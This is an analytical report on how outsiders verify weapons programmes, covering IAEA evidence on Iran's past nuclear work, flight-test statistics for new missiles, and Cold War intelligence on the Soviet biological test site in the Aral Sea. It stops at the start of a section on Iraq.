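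*Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes the IAEA's conclusion that Iran carried out several explosive tests in 2003 at Marivan, an outdoor range. Four used full-size, half-spherical versions of the explosive system that squeezes a bomb's core. Such tests show designers whether the squeeze is even, and have no plausible civilian use.

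The IAEA also concluded that Iran was planning a "cold test", an explosion of a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. A cold test is commonly the last experiment before a country builds the weapon. In 2025 the agency still had no information on whether Iran had carried out the test.

The delays at the four sites in the report varied a good deal, as the dates from Albright and colleagues show.

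| Site | What the IAEA believes Iran did there | Alleged clean-up | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Developed weapon components, 2003 | Late 2003 to early 2004 | June 2004 |
| Varamin | Processed uranium, until 2003 | 2004 | 2020 |
| Marivan | Tested explosives, 2003 | 2019 to 2021 | August 2020 |
| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or equipment, 2009 to 2018 | 2018 to 2019 | 2019 |

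Reaching a site quickly did not guarantee that inspectors would find evidence. At Lavisan-Shian, researchers published satellite images of the demolition, and inspectors used them to get access within months. But Iran had already cleaned the site so thoroughly that they could not take useful samples, and it would not let them examine the rubble it had taken away. At Marivan, inspectors arrived 17 years after the tests and still found particles of man-made uranium, though they could not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished.

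Much of the rest came from leaked or stolen documents. Lipin (2024) reports in *Researchers* that an unnamed source gave Iranian papers from 2006 to the physicist David Albright and *The Times* of London. In 2018 Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, seized a large archive of the Iranian weapons programme in Tehran. The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that much of the IAEA's 2025 account began with evidence from Mossad.

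Iran disputed this evidence in a reply that the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It called the documents forgeries and said that photographs from an enemy state proved nothing. Iran said the explosions at Marivan had disposed of old munitions and that scrap-metal scavengers had knocked down a building there. It also said saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites with uranium, and complained that the IAEA's board had closed the whole matter in 2015.

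The uranium is the evidence that depends least on Israel. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad (IAEA (2025)). Munitions disposal doesn't explain those particles, so Iran also has to claim sabotage. But particles can't show what an explosion was for, so the agency relies on the documents and photographs for that. For a reader who rejects them, the remaining evidence is an explosives range and some unexplained uranium.

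The complaint about the closed file is weaker. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls it unconvincing because accounting for undeclared nuclear material is the IAEA's ordinary job, whatever its past purpose.

Outsiders learned the outline of Iran's programme much sooner than the details. By 2011 the IAEA considered its information credible overall, because independent sources agreed about the technical content, the people and the dates. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons work before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards without such coordination. It had no credible indications of weapons-related work after 2009. The tests at Marivan became public only in the following decade.

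### The dispute over Parchin

The dispute over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, was about a single building. In 2011 the IAEA showed interest in visiting it because of reports that Iran had used a chamber there for explosives tests. Satellite pictures then showed Iran altering the site over several years. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, went there with his head of safeguards on 20 September 2015.

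IAEA officials found the building empty. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* (2024), Iranian technicians took the samples, outside the agency's normal procedure. These contained two apparently processed particles of natural uranium. The IAEA judged this too little to show a connection with the use of nuclear material, but said that work at the site since February 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to conduct verification there.

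Sceptics thought the accusation was weak from the start. Truthout's *IAEA’s Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* points out that by 2015 the agency was presenting the chamber's purpose as an inference, whereas it had earlier cited intelligence from member states. This was a fair criticism at the time. The archive seized three years later contained photographs of a test chamber and an X-ray machine in a neighbouring building, Taleghan 2, along with documents about a larger chamber in the building Amano had visited. If the archive is genuine, it is much better evidence than the inspectors had.

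On 25 October 2024 Israel bombed Taleghan 2. The news site Axios reported that Iran had recently been using it for weapons research, and a Western government told the Institute for Science and International Security that it also had evidence of this. There is little public evidence. Satellite images from the previous few years show a white vehicle occasionally parked outside and unidentified equipment stacked along one wall.

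Within ten days of the strike, Iran had covered the ruins with a makeshift structure and put up screens. This suggests it had something to hide, though a military complex also has secrets unrelated to nuclear work. Grossi said the agency had no information that nuclear material had been present. The institute pointed out that nobody had claimed it was, and that weapons research doesn't always require nuclear material. But it concluded that it could not say definitively what had gone on inside.

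### Work that exists only on computers

In the summer of 2024, American news outlets reported that US and Israeli officials were worried about Iranian computer modelling and metallurgy that could help in building a bomb. In 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, had told Congress that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable nuclear device. In its July 2024 report, the office dropped that statement and said instead that Iran had "undertaken activities that better position it to produce a nuclear device", if it chose to.

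The office would not tell Lipin, a Voice of America reporter, which activities it meant. Albright thought computer modelling was at least part of the reason for the new wording, while Axios connected the change to the work at Parchin. A spokesperson for the office said Iran's supreme leader had not decided to resume the programme suspended in 2003. The new wording was therefore a judgment about Iran's capabilities, and the agencies had not changed their view of its intentions.

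Albright's institute looked for signs of the modelling in Iran's scientific journals. *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* (Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright, 2024) surveyed several hundred recent papers and examined 157 closely. It found simulations of nuclear reactions, of explosives and of materials under extreme pressure, and concluded that Iran was probably advancing its weapons work under academic cover.

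The papers alone don't establish that. The researchers picked them because their subjects could be relevant to weapons, and reactor designers around the world also use much of the software described in them. A similar search in a country with reactors and no suspected bomb programme might also find many papers, but the survey includes no such comparison. Albright himself told Lipin that it was "not obvious" from the documents that their authors were working on weapons codes.

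The case depends more on Iran's history. Gorwitz and colleagues cite a leaked plan, published in 2009, to move sensitive neutron research into universities and hire graduate students who might not know what the research was for. They also cite an Iranian defence ministry spokesman, who said the organisation that grew out of the old weapons programme had contracts with 100 universities. This history makes their suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show which of the 157 papers, if any, belong to a weapons project.

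Modelling would also be more useful to Iran than to most newcomers. Its scientists can compare the non-nuclear part of their simulations with measurements from the explosives tests of 2003, so they may need fewer new experiments. Albright said the modelling could save time, but that outsiders didn't know enough to say how much. He thought Iran could build a bomb in less than six months. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, did not think the research had cut the time needed for a first crude bomb to less than three to six months.

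### The ban on modelling a bomb

Iran had promised not to do such modelling. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited its uranium enrichment, and a part called Section T also covered the work of turning uranium into a weapon. Iran agreed not to design, develop, acquire or use:

- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- explosive systems suitable for setting off such a device from many points at once;
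- fast cameras and X-ray machines suitable for developing one;
- neutron sources driven by explosives.

Iran could seek permission to use the explosive systems and cameras for other purposes, under monitoring, but the bans on bomb models and neutron sources had no exceptions.

Olli Heinonen, who had spent 27 years at the IAEA, told a congressional committee soon after the deal that parts of this would be extremely hard to verify. Sherman reports in *Former IAEA Official* that Heinonen named computer models and explosive systems, citing their non-nuclear nature and "lack of easy signature to spot". An enrichment plant needs a large building, specialised machinery and uranium that inspectors can measure. A bomb model may need only an office and a computer that the country already owns for other purposes.

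Blanc (2017) defends the provision in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*. The IAEA had a clear mandate to monitor it and had confirmed that it was doing so. Blanc reports that the agency believed its ordinary powers would cover 90 to 95 percent of that mandate, and the deal gave it further rights to demand access to any site. He also notes that nobody had credibly alleged a violation. Amano had said that "our tools are limited" and that it would help if the governments behind the deal clarified the rules, but no case had yet required clarification.

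Blanc opposed a detailed list of forbidden equipment because Iran could have treated it as permission to use anything just below the limits. He preferred to have the agency investigate suspicious cases one at a time.

Blanc shows that inspectors would have had the authority to follow up a lead, which the deal's opponents were disputing in 2017. Heinonen objects that they might never get one. The 90 to 95 percent refers to the agency's legal powers, not its chance of finding a hidden model. Because a hidden model could go undetected, the lack of any known violation by 2017 was fairly weak evidence that Iran was complying with the modelling ban. Blanc himself relied partly on Western intelligence, which would probably have supplied a lead through an informant or a stolen file.

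Section T's ban was still useful. Iran could not have defended a leaked bomb simulation as legitimate research, because the simulation would have breached the deal whatever its stated purpose. Gorwitz and colleagues complain that nobody seriously implemented Section T, but they treat it as a benchmark for judging Iran.

The extra monitoring that Iran accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal was tested only briefly. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran stopped the extra monitoring in February 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes the deal as effectively no longer in force.

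### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear work than they did in 2024. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the IAEA then withdrew its inspectors. More strikes began in February 2026. A year after the first attacks, the agency was still asking Iran what had become of its enriched uranium and when inspections could fully resume, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

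Official assessments have mostly been restrained. In 2025, before the strikes, US intelligence said publicly that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in March 2026 that in June 2025 the agency had no information of a systematic Iranian programme to build one. The 2026 US threat assessment says that Iran had intended to try to recover from the first strikes, but it doesn't address Iran's weapons work. In a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.

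The most alarmed public assessments come largely from Albright's institute. Albright and his colleagues argue that Iran's weapons work continued after 2003 in a smaller, better disguised form, and that the IAEA's description of a "structured" programme ending that year is misleading. The institute's claims about Taleghan 2 and the university papers support this view, but those claims come from the same few researchers and depend partly on governments that have not shown their evidence. The Congressional Research Service, however, notes that IAEA reports indicate Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable system for detonating the explosives.

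Both sides worry about Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA believes Iran still has about 441 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, which would need relatively little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the material was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it.

Negotiators concentrated on Iran's uranium because they could count it. They used "breakout", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, as a public measure of how close it was to a weapon. US officials have also estimated how long the remaining weapons work would take. In April 2022 a State Department official put it at about a year, and in March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said several months without explaining his assumptions. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service described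 the current estimate as unclear.

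## How many flights does a new missile need, and could simulation replace them?

A government that wants to threaten a distant country needs a missile as well as a bomb. It can't hide a missile flight the way it can hide its computer models of the bomb. But countries still need flight tests to develop new missiles, find out how reliable the finished ones are, and train crews, according to Wright (2019) in *North Korea’s Missiles and the US-NK Summit*. They typically test a new missile dozens of times before deploying it.

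Engineers have long known why ground tests are not enough. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, a 1954 paper, explains that laboratories could measure a missile's reliability if it met only one or two kinds of stress, but in flight it meets many at once. Machines like Sandia's superfuge can now combine several stresses on one part, but nobody can do this on the ground for a whole missile with its engines burning.

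### The first twenty flights

In *Why a Formal End to North Korean Missile Testing Makes Sense* (38 North, 2019), the missile engineer Michael Elleman reviewed the flight records of ten early Soviet and American missiles. On average across nine of them, fewer than half of each missile's first ten launches succeeded. In the next ten, 74 percent succeeded, for a success rate of 61 percent over all twenty.

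Missiles typically began to improve consistently after about 16 flights. The Soviet R-9A took about 21. The American Atlas-C and -D took 11, but their engineers had already launched 17 prototypes.

Engineers fixed faults between flights, so the twentieth missile was usually better than the first. A country that stops after three or four flights misses most of that improvement. But it may have less to learn than the first missile builders did, since it has better computers and can copy parts that already work.

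North Korea had both advantages in 2016, when it launched up to eight Musudan intermediate-range missiles. Analysts believe it based the Musudan on a Soviet submarine-launched missile. All but one of the launches failed catastrophically.

### North Korea's long-range flights

The next North Korean missile, the Hwasong-12, failed on its first three launches in 2017 and then apparently worked three times in a row, which is roughly what Elleman's averages would predict. The country's first intercontinental missiles did not fit the pattern. All three launches that year, two of the Hwasong-14 and one of the Hwasong-15, seemed to succeed.

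Elleman doubted that these flights proved much. North Korea had fired the missiles almost straight up, so that they came down in the nearby sea. A missile aimed at the United States would fly a much flatter path, with different loads on its structure as it climbed. Ground stations in North Korea also could not track the last 20 kilometres of the descent, where heat and pressure are worst, and no public report mentioned ships near the impact area to collect the data. North Korea's engineers may therefore not know whether the dummy warheads survived.

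North Korea has since flown larger missiles, including the Hwasong-17 in 2022, the Hwasong-18 in 2023 and the Hwasong-19 in 2024, according to CSIS. After the Hwasong-19's only flight, a South Korean military official said it probably needed more tests, such as one on a normal trajectory (The Korea Times, 2024).

North Korea then flew no intercontinental missiles in 2025. 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026) counts about 15 ballistic missile launches that year, all but one short-range, compared with 69 in 2022, 31 in 2023 and 41 in 2024. The article attributes the drop partly to politics and partly to the completion of several development programmes.

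In October 2025 North Korea paraded a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-20. Its engineers had fired the first-stage motor nine times on the ground, according to 38 North's *It Is Autumn in North Korea, and the Missiles Are Changing* (2025), but the missile had not flown by April 2026. By then North Korea had announced a ground test of a motor about 20 percent more powerful. It would most likely use the extra power to carry several warheads. 38 North's *A New Rocket Motor Further Muddles North Korea’s Solid-Propellant ICBM Outlook* (2026) estimates that developing a multiple-warhead missile would take at least several successful flights over a few years, since the only multiple-warhead test North Korea has announced, in June 2024, failed.

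Shorter-range flights have continued. On 3 October 2026 North Korea launched an intermediate-range missile. Panda (2026) considers it the country's most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20, in *How North Korea’s newest ‘hypersonic’ missile could foil adversary defenses*. The launch on 12 October was North Korea's sixteenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea reports test-firing of 'tactical' ballistic missile to improve weapons systems* (2026). That number can't be compared directly with 38 North's totals, because some counts treat several missiles fired together as one launch.

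The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Missile Launch Activity* (2023) puts the failure rate of North Korean launches at roughly 50 percent until 1994, 23 percent from then until 2011 and 15 percent from 2011 to 2023. Reliability did improve, but the recent figure is a poor guide to how a new intercontinental missile would perform, because it includes many launches of old, well-understood missiles and some launches were exercises or political messages.

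### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a missile has the same chance R of working on every flight, and one flight doesn't affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that the reliability is at least R, the makers need a run of successes so long that a missile with a lower reliability would have had less than a 1 − C chance of producing it. They can find the length of that run by setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C, which gives

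n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, this is ln(0.1)/ln(0.9), or 21.9, so the makers need 22 flights without a failure.

| Reliability to be shown | Flights needed at 90% confidence | Flights needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |

A single failure raises the required number of flights from 22 to 38. The same formula can be used to calculate the minimum reliability that a flight record supports. The Hwasong-19's one success in one flight supports 90 percent confidence only that its reliability is above 10 percent. Three successes in three flights would raise that minimum to 46 percent.

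The US Joint Chiefs of Staff used a similar rule in the 1980s, requiring 90 percent confidence that a missile's true reliability was no more than ten percentage points below the rate observed in operational tests. *The MX Missile Test Program* (Dombey 1986), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, applied this rule to the ten-warhead MX missile. The Air Force would need at least 22 flights, even if none failed.

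The Air Force probably expected about 90 percent of the flights to succeed. If so, it needed at least 36 flights, 32 of them successful, to satisfy the rule. A missile with a true reliability of 90 percent would still have about a 30 percent chance of achieving fewer than 32 successes in 36 flights. The Air Force planned only 24 flights, all of which would have to succeed to satisfy the rule. The same missile would have about an 8 percent chance of doing that.

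After those flights, the Air Force planned to fire about seven missiles a year to check for ageing. It intended to buy 193 MX missiles, 143 for testing and 50 for deployment. Dombey still considered the programme modest by American standards.

| Missile | Development tests | Operational tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman I | 56 | 210 |
| Minuteman II | 20 | 171 |
| Minuteman III | 25 | 242 |
| Trident I | 25 | 208 |
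| Trident II (planned) | 30 | 356 |
| MX (planned) | 20 | 108 |

Most of these flights were for measuring and monitoring a finished missile. A country that skipped them could still have a working missile, but it would know much less about how reliable the missile was.

### Counting a simulation as flights

The Air Force defended its 24 flights with Bayesian statistics, which requires a starting estimate called a prior. Dombey thought this was reasonable in principle, because the Air Force already had results from development flights and component tests. But instead of using those results, it chose a mathematical prior that gave heavy weight to reliabilities near 100 percent, so very few flights would be needed to confirm that the missile worked. The budget office could find no practical justification for that prior.

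A simulation could provide a better-founded prior than the simplest choice, a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. With a uniform prior, the probability that the reliability is above 90 percent after n successes and no failures is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This probability passes 90 percent after 21 successes, one fewer than in the table, because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success.

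Suppose the designers trust their simulation as much as ten successful flights. They add ten to the exponent and need only 11 real successes. If they credited the simulation with 21 successful flights, they would not need any real flights.

This calculation is weak because the simulated flights all come from one model. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all the missiles share a flaw that the model omits and that makes every flight fail. However many times the designers run the simulation, that chance stays at 20 percent because the flaw is missing from every run, so they cannot be more than 80 percent confident that the missile is reliable.

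One successful flight removes that doubt, since a missile with the flaw would have failed. The designers can then go back to their original calculation, and still need 11 successes in total. If the first flight fails instead, the probability of a shared flaw jumps from 20 to 75 percent, because a sound missile with ten successes to its credit would fail only about one time in 12. (The ten flights and the 20 percent are invented, and designers would have to estimate both from how well the model had predicted earlier flights.)

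Few real flaws cause a failure every time. Suppose there is a 20 percent probability that a missile design has a flaw, and that missiles with the flaw still work one time in ten. One successful flight cuts that probability to about 3 percent, and a second cuts it to well under 1 percent. A flaw that causes failures less often takes more flights to rule out. The MX's third-stage nozzle extension failed on the first, third and seventh flights, so engineers who had seen only the fourth, fifth and sixth would have thought it was fine.

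A flight also rules out only the flaws that its conditions would expose, so North Korea's steep launches can't rule out a weakness that appears only on a flatter path. Elleman calculated that if each missile had a 40 percent chance of working, a salvo of three would have nearly an 80 percent chance of landing at least one warhead on the United States, ignoring missile defences. This assumes that the failures are independent. If the missiles share a flaw that appears on the flatter path, they will all fail, however many are launched.

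### What other countries learn from a flight

Foreign governments sometimes know about a launch before it happens. South Korea reported on 30 October 2024 that North Korea had put an intercontinental missile on its mobile launcher, and the Hwasong-19 flew the next day, according to CSIS's *Hwasong-19*. Foreign governments can also detect failures that the testing country would prefer not to disclose. On 7 April 2026, South Korea's military detected a projectile from near Pyongyang that disappeared early in its flight, according to Financial News' *ROK JCS* (2026).

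A missile's range is fairly easy to estimate, even when it is fired almost straight up. Radars measure how high it goes and how long it flies. Analysts use these figures to calculate its speed when the engines stop, and then how far that speed would take it on a flatter path. They used this method to estimate that the Hwasong-15 could travel 13,000 kilometres, although the missile they tracked came down in the sea off Japan.

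The payload is harder to judge, because a missile flies higher with a light dummy than with a real warhead. Photographs can help. When the Hwasong-19 flew longer and higher than the Hwasong-18, some analysts suspected Russian assistance. 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Solid ICBM Probably Intended for MIRVs* (2024) points out that the new missile was visibly longer, which was enough to explain the difference. Because the older missile could already reach the whole United States, the article concludes that the extra power was probably for a heavier payload.

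Observers can also check what a government says about its own missile. North Korea said the missile it launched on 3 October 2026 hit a target 1,000 kilometres away (Kim, 2026, *North Korea says hypersonic missile flew 1,000km, exceeding Seoul, Tokyo reports*), but South Korea measured a little over 700 kilometres (Euronews, 2026, *North Korea fires intermediate-range missile, claiming evasive flight*). North Korea may have exaggerated, as South Korea often accuses it of doing, or the radars may have lost a low-flying missile below the horizon before it landed. Tracking data can't confirm the AI features that North Korea also advertised in the missile.

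Accuracy is the hardest thing for outsiders to learn about a missile. Radar can show them roughly where a warhead came down, but not where the crew was aiming. They need the missile's telemetry to learn that and much of what happens inside the missile.

Ground tests reveal less than flight tests. *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine* (Zwirko, 2026) reports, based on satellite images, that North Korea appeared to test a long-range missile engine on a stand in November 2026. Such images can show that an engine fired, but not whether the guidance works or the stages separate.

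### Telemetry and the treaties

A missile's telemetry includes its acceleration. Heavier missiles accelerate more slowly under the same thrust, so an analyst who knows the thrust can work out the weight of the payload. Telemetry can also show how many times the last stage manoeuvred to release a warhead. During the Cold War both superpowers intercepted telemetry from each other's flights using ships, aircraft and ground stations, and both had reason to encrypt their own.

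START I, the 1991 arms reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, largely banned that encryption. After each flight of a long-range missile, the testing country also had to hand over recordings of the telemetry and the information needed to interpret them. The two sides needed the data because the treaty limited how much weight their missiles could carry and how many warheads the missiles could be counted as carrying.

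New START, which took effect in 2011, had no limit on payload weight, so its telemetry exchange was mainly a gesture of openness. Each year the two governments exchanged data on an equal number of launches, up to five. The testing country chose which launches to share, so it could withhold data from its most revealing flights.

The telemetry exchange stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded that June by ceasing to provide telemetry. The expiry ended the legal obligation to resume the exchange. It also ended the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and other means of monitoring. Losing that ban may matter more in the long run, because satellites and radars cover every flight, while the exchange covered only a few.

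A separate 1988 agreement to give advance notice of long-range launches did not expire with New START. North Korea, China and Iran were never part of the telemetry exchanges, so outsiders have always judged their missiles by what they could intercept, track and photograph.

### Missiles that entered service after few flights

A missile engineer once told Geoff Forden, an MIT researcher, that "no one in their right mind" would field a missile after one successful test. North Korea seems to have done so with the Nodong. Forden's table in Arms Control Wonk's *Why do we test things?* (2008) lists two North Korean flights, one of them successful. Apparently this was enough for the country to start selling the missile abroad. Analysts have proposed explanations, but Forden doubted that anyone understood the decision.

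Russia put its RS-24 into service after three flights, all successful. The RS-24 was probably an existing missile, the Topol-M, with more warheads, so its makers could rely on the Topol-M's longer record. The US laboratories make the same argument for new warheads that are close to tested ones.

Russia took a bigger gamble with the Sarmat, a heavier missile. In September 2023 the head of Russia's space agency said it had gone on combat duty, though its only publicly known successful flight by then had been in April 2022. A year after his statement, satellite images showed a large crater where the missile's test silo had been.

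The Musudan shows even more clearly the risk of deploying a missile after too few flight tests. South Korea reported it in service years before its first known launch, so North Korea may have kept it in its arsenal for most of a decade without knowing that it usually failed. The missile may still have had some deterrent value, because other governments didn't know this either.

Dombey (1986) points out in *The MX Missile Test Program and Alternatives* that American forces kept the Titan deployed for more than 15 years without a flight test. But crews had flown it many times before that period, so the uncertainty was about ageing, as it is with today's nuclear warheads.

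Iraq, by contrast, flew its short-range Al Samoud II 24 times, with 22 successes. It used the last 11 flights to measure the missile's range under different conditions. Forden wondered whether someone powerful was making money from every launch. He also noted that if other countries tested like this, nobody would fail to notice them developing an intercontinental missile.

A country can make up for missing flight tests with a cautious design. North Korea probably uses a blunt, 1960s type of re-entry vehicle on its long-range missiles to increase confidence that the warhead will survive a descent the country has never tested at full range. As with a first nuclear weapon, the extra margin has a drawback, in this case a less accurate missile.

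### What digital engineering has changed

Digital engineering means keeping one connected set of computer models of a weapon, from the first design through manufacture and testing. Its supporters expect it to help engineers find more faults before flight testing begins, and so need fewer flights. Recent American experience offers little evidence of this so far.

The Air Force's hypersonic ARRW is a glider that a rocket carries to more than five times the speed of sound. In 2021, three tests failed before it reached that speed. In two, the missile never left the bomber, and in the third it dropped but its motor did not light. Its second successful flight was in July 2022, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Notable Missile Tests*. Hypersonic airflow is very hard to simulate, but all three tests failed before the missile encountered it, when its parts first had to work together.

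SpaceX had a similar problem with its small Falcon 1 rocket, which failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008. Forden believed that on the third flight the first stage kept producing a little thrust after shutdown and bumped into the second stage. He traced this to SpaceX's wish to reuse the engine, which ruled out a more abrupt way of stopping it. Experienced engineers could have modelled the leftover thrust, but only if they had realised that it mattered.

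In June 2025 GAO reported that the Air Force had cut the number of planned test flights for another hypersonic programme, the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, from seven to five. The design had taken longer than expected, so the programme had to fit its flights into the time left. Officials thought five would give them enough confidence to begin production. They may be right, but by the formula above, five successes out of five would show with 90 percent confidence only that the missile works at least 63 percent of the time.

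The Army's Dark Eagle, a truck-launched missile that carries a hypersonic glider, was hard to evaluate because it had so few test flights. Problems before launch stopped two planned flights in 2023, and the missile flew successfully in June and December 2024. In early 2025, the Pentagon's testing office reported that it did not have enough data to judge whether the weapon was effective or reliable. Simulation could not make up for the missing data, because the office also wanted more data to validate the models that predict what the weapon would do to a target.

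The Air Force promoted its next intercontinental missile, Sentinel, as a showcase for digital engineering, and its designers used computers to compare an enormous number of possible versions. The first flight was due by the end of 2023, but in early 2026 the Air Force was planning it for 2027. Until then, nobody can check the missile models against a flight. The delay doesn't show that the models are bad, because most of the programme's cost growth comes from silos and other ground facilities.

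None of these programmes fairly tests what digital engineering can do at its best. GAO found in 2024 that the Pentagon's hypersonic programmes were not making full use of modern digital tools. A better-run programme might avoid some early failures and need fewer flights to correct its design.

Simulation is most likely to replace flights late in a programme, when the missile works and engineers want to know how it behaves across a range of conditions. Iraq's last 11 Al Samoud II flights were of this kind, and a model calibrated on the first 13 could probably have replaced many of them. Simulation could not have replaced the first few flights, because Iraq's engineers were still finding out what they had overlooked.

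## What have field trials of chemical and biological agents revealed, and could computation replace them?

Unlike missile flights, field trials of chemical and biological agents have generally come to the attention of foreign governments late, if at all.

| Trials | When they began | First outside suspicion | Firm evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet island in the Aral Sea | By 1936 | German wartime files, which reached US analysts in 1951 | 1989 to 1992, from defectors |
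| Iraq | 1988 | Late 1980s, about the programme in general | 1995, from inspectors and Iraqi documents |
| Aum Shinrikyo's Australian farm | 1993 or 1994 | None known before the cult's attacks | 1995, from a police investigation |

### Why armies went outdoors

A laboratory test on animals can't show how much of an agent would reach people some distance away in real weather. A commander needs to know this to plan an attack and to judge whether the agent might drift back over friendly troops. In 1969 the CIA thought Soviet officers were sceptical of biological weapons partly because their effects were unpredictable. Large programmes held field trials to make them more predictable.

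The Soviet Union opened its first outdoor site in the 1920s near Volsk, on the Volga, where German and Soviet units trained jointly with chemical weapons. It later moved its biological trials to Vozrozhdeniye, a remote island in the Aral Sea. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the island site was fully working by 1936, closed during the Second World War and reopened in the 1950s. From then on, it was the only place where the Soviets ran realistic outdoor tests of their biological weapons.

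They also tested protective equipment there. This complicates verification, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons but allows defensive work. Even an observer who was certain a trial had taken place might not know its purpose.

### The island in the Aral Sea

*The Enigma of Soviet BW*, by the CIA analysts Lexow and Hoptman, described in 1965 how the agency had tried to find out what the island was for. The first lead, a report by the former German intelligence officer Walter Hirsch, reached US analysts in 1951. Much of its material on chemical weapons matched other information, so the analysts took its biological claims seriously.

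They then read everything they could find about the Aral Sea, including surveys of its fishing, geology and marine life. They learned the island once had a prison camp and a small fishing village. The CIA's *Geographic Intelligence Report Ostrov Vozrozhdeniya* covered the island's vegetation and climate, to help the agency judge whether it would suit biological tests. Two secret informants said guards kept people away but didn't say what they were guarding.

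In 1957 the analysts finally got aerial photographs, which showed more than 150 buildings in two settlements, barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled area that looked like a laboratory, and five outlying sites with towers. They rejected every other explanation they considered, including a missile base, a prison and a fish-processing plant, but were sure only that the place was military.

Lexow and Hoptman gave three reasons for not calling it a biological test site. The measuring grids looked too small and unlike those at known proving grounds. They saw no sign of the air support such tests would need. And people seemed to be living on Konstantin, a small island directly downwind.

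Reports from the previous year by NPIC, the US centre that interpreted reconnaissance photographs, weaken all three. *Aralsk Airfield, USSR* (1964) identified a mainland airfield as the island's probable air support base because of flights recorded between the two. *Recent Changes on Vozrozhdeniya and Konstantin Islands, USSR* (1964) described a large new grid, a new test site, stained animal pens and heavily used roads, and mentioned that a grid on Konstantin had disappeared. If Konstantin had a grid, Konstantin was probably part of the installation and not a village that happened to be in the way.

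Yet Lexow and Hoptman wrote that nothing since 1959 had further indicated what the island was for. Their article had a lower classification than the photographic reports, so they may have had to leave this evidence out. Or they may not have seen it, or may have found it unconvincing.

They also argued that a highly developed Soviet programme should have come to light by then, as the nuclear and chemical ones had. This inference was risky because they took the lack of clear evidence as a sign that the programme was small, although they had just explained how little they could see.

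They may still have been roughly right about its size at the time. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, said it was so unproductive in the 1960s that the military command considered ending it. The programme's great expansion began in the early 1970s, as the Soviet Union was signing the treaty banning such weapons.

### How large the Soviet programme was

Most of the new work took place in laboratories and factories, many of which also made ordinary medicines. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, puts the programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly lists five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. The staff figure is approximate. It comes largely from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian part, and Smithson's numbers for the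 programme's three largest branches add up to about 55,000.

American reports in the 1980s connected at least seven military facilities with the programme. Analysts had also noticed that other ministries might be involved, but their colleagues didn't necessarily believe them. Doug MacEachin, who then ran arms control at the CIA, later said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they went beyond the evidence.

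The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) stated firmly that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme, but it still called the island a "candidate" test installation, 29 years after the first photographs. The agency relied much more on evidence from a 1979 accident, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Its information about the accident was also poor, and it estimated that up to about a hundred times as much anthrax had escaped as Smithson reports.

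One trial on the island may have killed civilians without anyone abroad noticing. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. About thirty years later Tucker, an American specialist on biological weapons, studied a Soviet report on the outbreak and thought an open-air weapons test might have caused it. Smithson treats this as established. Zilinskas also attributes the outbreak to a test, but dates the outbreak to 1972. He says the wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist.

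The real scale of the Soviet effort became clear only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted early in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and Alibek went to the United States later that year. Some American officials found the defectors hard to believe, and one scientific debriefer called part of Alibek's account "sheer fantasy".

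The trials therefore gave some warning, because they required a test site on the island, the only part of the programme that looked suspicious from the air. But the photographs were never enough to establish what the island was for, and they could not have shown how large the rest of the programme was.

### Iraq's trials

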